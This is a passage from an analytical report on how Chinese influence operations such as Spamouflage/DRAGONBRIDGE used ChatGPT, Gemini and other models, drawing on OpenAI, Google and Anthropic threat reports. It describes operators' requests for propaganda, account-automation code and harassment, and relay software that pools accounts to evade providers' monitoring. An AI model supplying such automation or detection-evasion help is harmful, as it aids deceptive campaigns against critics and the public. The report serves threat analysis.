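OpenAI reported on the same network, known as Spamouflage, eight months before Google published its study. On 30 May 2024, it announced that the network had used OpenAI's models to debug code, research media and write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). OpenAI's full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), had a section headed "Productivity gains", the phrase Google later used in its own conclusion.

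### What the network did with ChatGPT

Some of the operators' requests to ChatGPT closely resemble those Google later described. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), a case study from the same report, operators looked up news and current events, asked how to apply for developer accounts on social media, and had ChatGPT summarise posts by critics of the Chinese government. In 2023 they also used ChatGPT to help with the code, though not to write the text, for revealscum.com, a website that published personal information about critics in the Chinese diaspora and called them traitors.

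Operators did use it to write some of the network's other material. In late 2023 they generated articles accusing Japan of damaging the sea by releasing wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, which OpenAI found on Medium, Blogspot and the Japanese site ameblo.jp. In April 2024 they generated English comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School. One X account posted the first comment and other accounts from the network replied to it, but no real users joined in.

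OpenAI found no sign that the network had gained an audience by using AI. For some posts, the only views seemed to come from OpenAI's own investigators. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category 2 operations post on many platforms, but nobody outside the network significantly amplifies them.

AI also produced only a minority of the network's output. Many of the accounts that posted ChatGPT's text also posted, before and after, a larger amount that people had apparently written by hand, some of it in unidiomatic English that ChatGPT could have fixed.

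OpenAI's account is the best outside check on Google's finding about DRAGONBRIDGE, because it covers the same network at roughly the same time on a competitor's product. It supports the view that AI did little for the network's reach. It is less helpful on whether the operators mostly used AI for research, since OpenAI doesn't say what share of the prompts served each purpose. Writing is more prominent in OpenAI's account than in Google's. The operators may have preferred ChatGPT for writing and Gemini for looking things up, or OpenAI may have described mainly what it could trace, and only published text can be traced.

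Google hosts Blogspot pages through its Blogger service, so OpenAI's match shows that an AI company can trace a draft from a chatbot to one of them.

OpenAI's logs also contained requests unrelated to propaganda. One operator researched camera lenses, and another had ChatGPT complete what looked like a test for Communist Party members. If operators used Gemini the same way, some of the "general research" that Google counted may have been personal.

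### Google's verdict after January 2025

In November 2025, Google declared that adversaries had gone beyond using AI for productivity gains, because it had found malware that queries a language model while it runs. For example, the Russian group APT28 used a program against Ukraine that queried a model for commands to copy a victim's documents. Google saw nothing comparable from influence operators.

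The table shows Google's findings on influence operators in its next four reports. The September 2026 row relies on *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), a news account of that month's report.

| Google's report | What influence operators used AI for | What Google found of the results |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Research, articles, translation, building tools to automate part of their work | No generated articles in circulation, no confirmed automation, no breakthrough |
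| February 2026 | Research, articles, other "assets", localisation, coding | No generated content in circulation, no successful automation, no breakthrough |
| May 2026 | The same tasks, plus AI narration | No generated content in circulation, no breakthrough, but more success in building tools |
| September 2026 | Translation, content creation, building personas | Better productivity, no major leap |

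In the influence passages of the first three reports, Google doesn't name DRAGONBRIDGE but refers to influence operators in general or lists countries. In February 2026, it named China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia as sources of political satire and propaganda, some of it on printed posters. Chinese operators were therefore still active, but the passages don't show whether DRAGONBRIDGE was among those using Gemini or had started to write more with it.

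Google's failure to find the generated content in circulation is fairly weak evidence that operators never published it. Google had begun to connect hackers' prompts to real attacks. For example, one group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and soon afterwards targeted all of them in a phishing campaign. Google reported no such connection for propagandists, who may have discarded the drafts, rewritten them or posted them somewhere Google didn't look. The last two possibilities are hard to dismiss because OpenAI has repeatedly matched generated text to posts.

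The May 2026 report is the hardest to reconcile with the original verdict. Google wrote that influence operators appeared "more successful in developing tooling" for their work, and the passage no longer includes its earlier statement that it had seen no successful automation. Google gave no example of a tool and didn't say which country's operators had built one. A program that manages thousands of accounts would still be a productivity gain by Google's definition, but it could remove much of the labour that a network like DRAGONBRIDGE now puts into posting.

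In the executive summary of the same report, Google goes further than the findings, writing that AI tools "facilitate the fabrication of digital consensus" by generating synthetic media and deepfakes at scale. Its example is Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that, according to the detailed account, attached a fabricated montage to part of a genuine news video, with a voice-over that probably used AI to clone a real journalist's voice. The campaign had used impersonation for years, and Google presents the voice cloning as an improvement to that tactic. The passage contains no measurement of scale and no evidence that anyone came to believe in a false consensus, so the detailed finding of "no breakthrough" is more reliable.

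In September 2026 Google added that it had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign, as Mitchell reported. Such bots might well count as a new capability, because no team of police officers could hold individual conversations with hundreds of thousands of people. Google's observation is therefore more informative than another general statement about productivity.

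Hackers' use of AI had meanwhile advanced much further. The same September report describes attackers who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that all threat actors could be assumed to use AI and to have benefited from it. Google's 16 November update, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, opens by describing threat actors' move from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. Google's January 2025 assessment of hackers is clearly out of date, but its assessment of influence operators had changed little by September 2026.

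Google may also be getting less able to see who is using Gemini. In May 2026 it described Chinese hacking groups using relay software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and other tools that register accounts automatically. It did not report influence operators doing this, but the method would suit DRAGONBRIDGE, which already buys its Google accounts in bulk. If DRAGONBRIDGE adopted it, a study that starts from known accounts would miss more of its prompts.

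### Chinese campaigns on ChatGPT since 2025

Three weeks after Google's study, OpenAI disclosed two more uses of its tools in Chinese influence campaigns. In one, operators generated anti-American articles in Spanish, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). They were using the model to write propaganda for publication, which Google had seen DRAGONBRIDGE do only occasionally.

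OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more revealing case, involving a single ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, after she criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs.

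At the end of the month the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each by late November, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

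Good evidence links this user to DRAGONBRIDGE. The user described a website that exposed dissidents' personal details and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That exact phrase, in Chinese, is the logo of revealscum.com, whose code Spamouflage debugged with ChatGPT in 2023. The user may have worked in a different office from the people behind that site, since the reports mention teams in several provinces, but clearly knew about their work.

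Most of what this person wanted from ChatGPT was help with paperwork. They had it edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which makes it more plausible that some of DRAGONBRIDGE's questions to Gemini also went into briefings for superiors. One report claimed that 300 people in the user's province worked on influence operations. Another recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received more than 300 shares or comments. That is a success rate of under

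150/50,000 = 0.3%.

OpenAI could not verify the figure. But an official reporting to a superior has an incentive to make the results look good, so the figure is still evidence that the posts attracted little attention.

The case supports Google's view that a commercial chatbot gave these operators ordinary office help. It also shows the main weakness of judging their AI use from one company's logs, which is that OpenAI and Google can't see prompts to a model on someone else's machine. The user's reports describe using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers. The user also claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. A refusal from ChatGPT did little to hinder the campaign, and the same would probably be true of a refusal from Gemini.

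OpenAI drew a different lesson in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter announcing the findings, which argued that anyone still measuring China's influence operations by likes and retweets is missing the point. The user's reports describe efforts to frighten and exhaust individual critics. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, filed thousands of false complaints to get another critic's X account restricted, and posed as US immigration officials to threaten someone in America. OpenAI found that the X account had been restricted, and the false death reports had circulated in 2023. Harassment like this can work without an audience, which is a reason to take the operations seriously. But most of it depends on large numbers of staff, so it isn't evidence that AI has given the operators new capabilities. The clearest exception is the user's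 suggestion that some false complaints included AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns in which operators used ChatGPT mainly to produce posts. The first probably came from a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, according to *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The team wrote its prompts in Chinese and asked for comments in English and Chinese that appeared to come from ordinary Americans. Many of the comments blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. One request was for comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on a genuine local news story. OpenAI found the results on X, where accounts that were probably fake had posted them next to links to real reporting.

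This team also tried to automate its work, asking ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions on several platforms. The request resembles the tool-building that Google noticed in May, although OpenAI doesn't report whether the code worked. The team also had ChatGPT edit a Facebook strategy that covered believable personas, backup accounts and paid advertising, which is a more careful approach than DRAGONBRIDGE's usual mass of throwaway accounts.

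The second campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators requested short comments in bulk, as well as cartoons that had to include President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One operator described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI also found posts from this campaign on X and connected them to a wider group of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data.

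Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level, because it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centers and was itself a target, so it may have given the campaigns more attention than their size deserved. That interest also makes its admission that they had little effect more credible.

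OpenAI does not attribute either campaign to DRAGONBRIDGE. It mentions the network only to compare a campaign with DRAGONBRIDGE's 2022 attacks on rare-earth mining companies, so the two cases aren't evidence that DRAGONBRIDGE has moved from research to mass production. They do show that "mostly research" poorly describes how Chinese influence operators in general use chatbots. The two campaigns' lack of reach matches what OpenAI found about Spamouflage in 2024. But OpenAI reported in February 2025 that the Chinese operation behind the Spanish-language articles had placed them in mainstream Latin American news outlets.

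### Why more text hasn't brought more readers

A Russian case in OpenAI's February 2026 report helps explain this. An operator linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827.

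The size of the account is by far the most likely reason for the gap, because the same operator produced all six posts with the same model and prompt. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only six posts and their wording differed. DRAGONBRIDGE mostly has accounts like the second one. To reach more people, it might have to buy established accounts, pay influencers or build personas patiently, as the data center team planned to do.

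Published cases are also a poor guide to what is typical. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It devotes about 40 pages to influence operations, and the users Anthropic caught included state propaganda institutions, but Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases. OpenAI's case studies are selective too, so a series of reports about production and automation could partly reflect what companies find worth publishing. Google's January 2025 study gave a rough breakdown of all the activity Google had identified, and none of these later reports does that for Chinese operators.

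### A Chinese company's own system

Some Chinese propaganda systems may never use an American chatbot. In an August 2025 essay for the New York Times, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discussed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents described a system to collect social media data, build psychological profiles of individuals and use AI to write posts tailored to each one. GoLaxy had also gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The documents suggested work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the researchers had no evidence of a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling.

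If the system worked as described, it would challenge Google's verdict more than any of the chatbot cases, because human operators can't realistically write individually for thousands of people. But a company's plans and descriptions of its own product are weak evidence of how well it works, and the documents don't show how many real people the system had reached or persuaded. They also don't connect GoLaxy to DRAGONBRIDGE, whose known posts look nothing like personalised persuasion.
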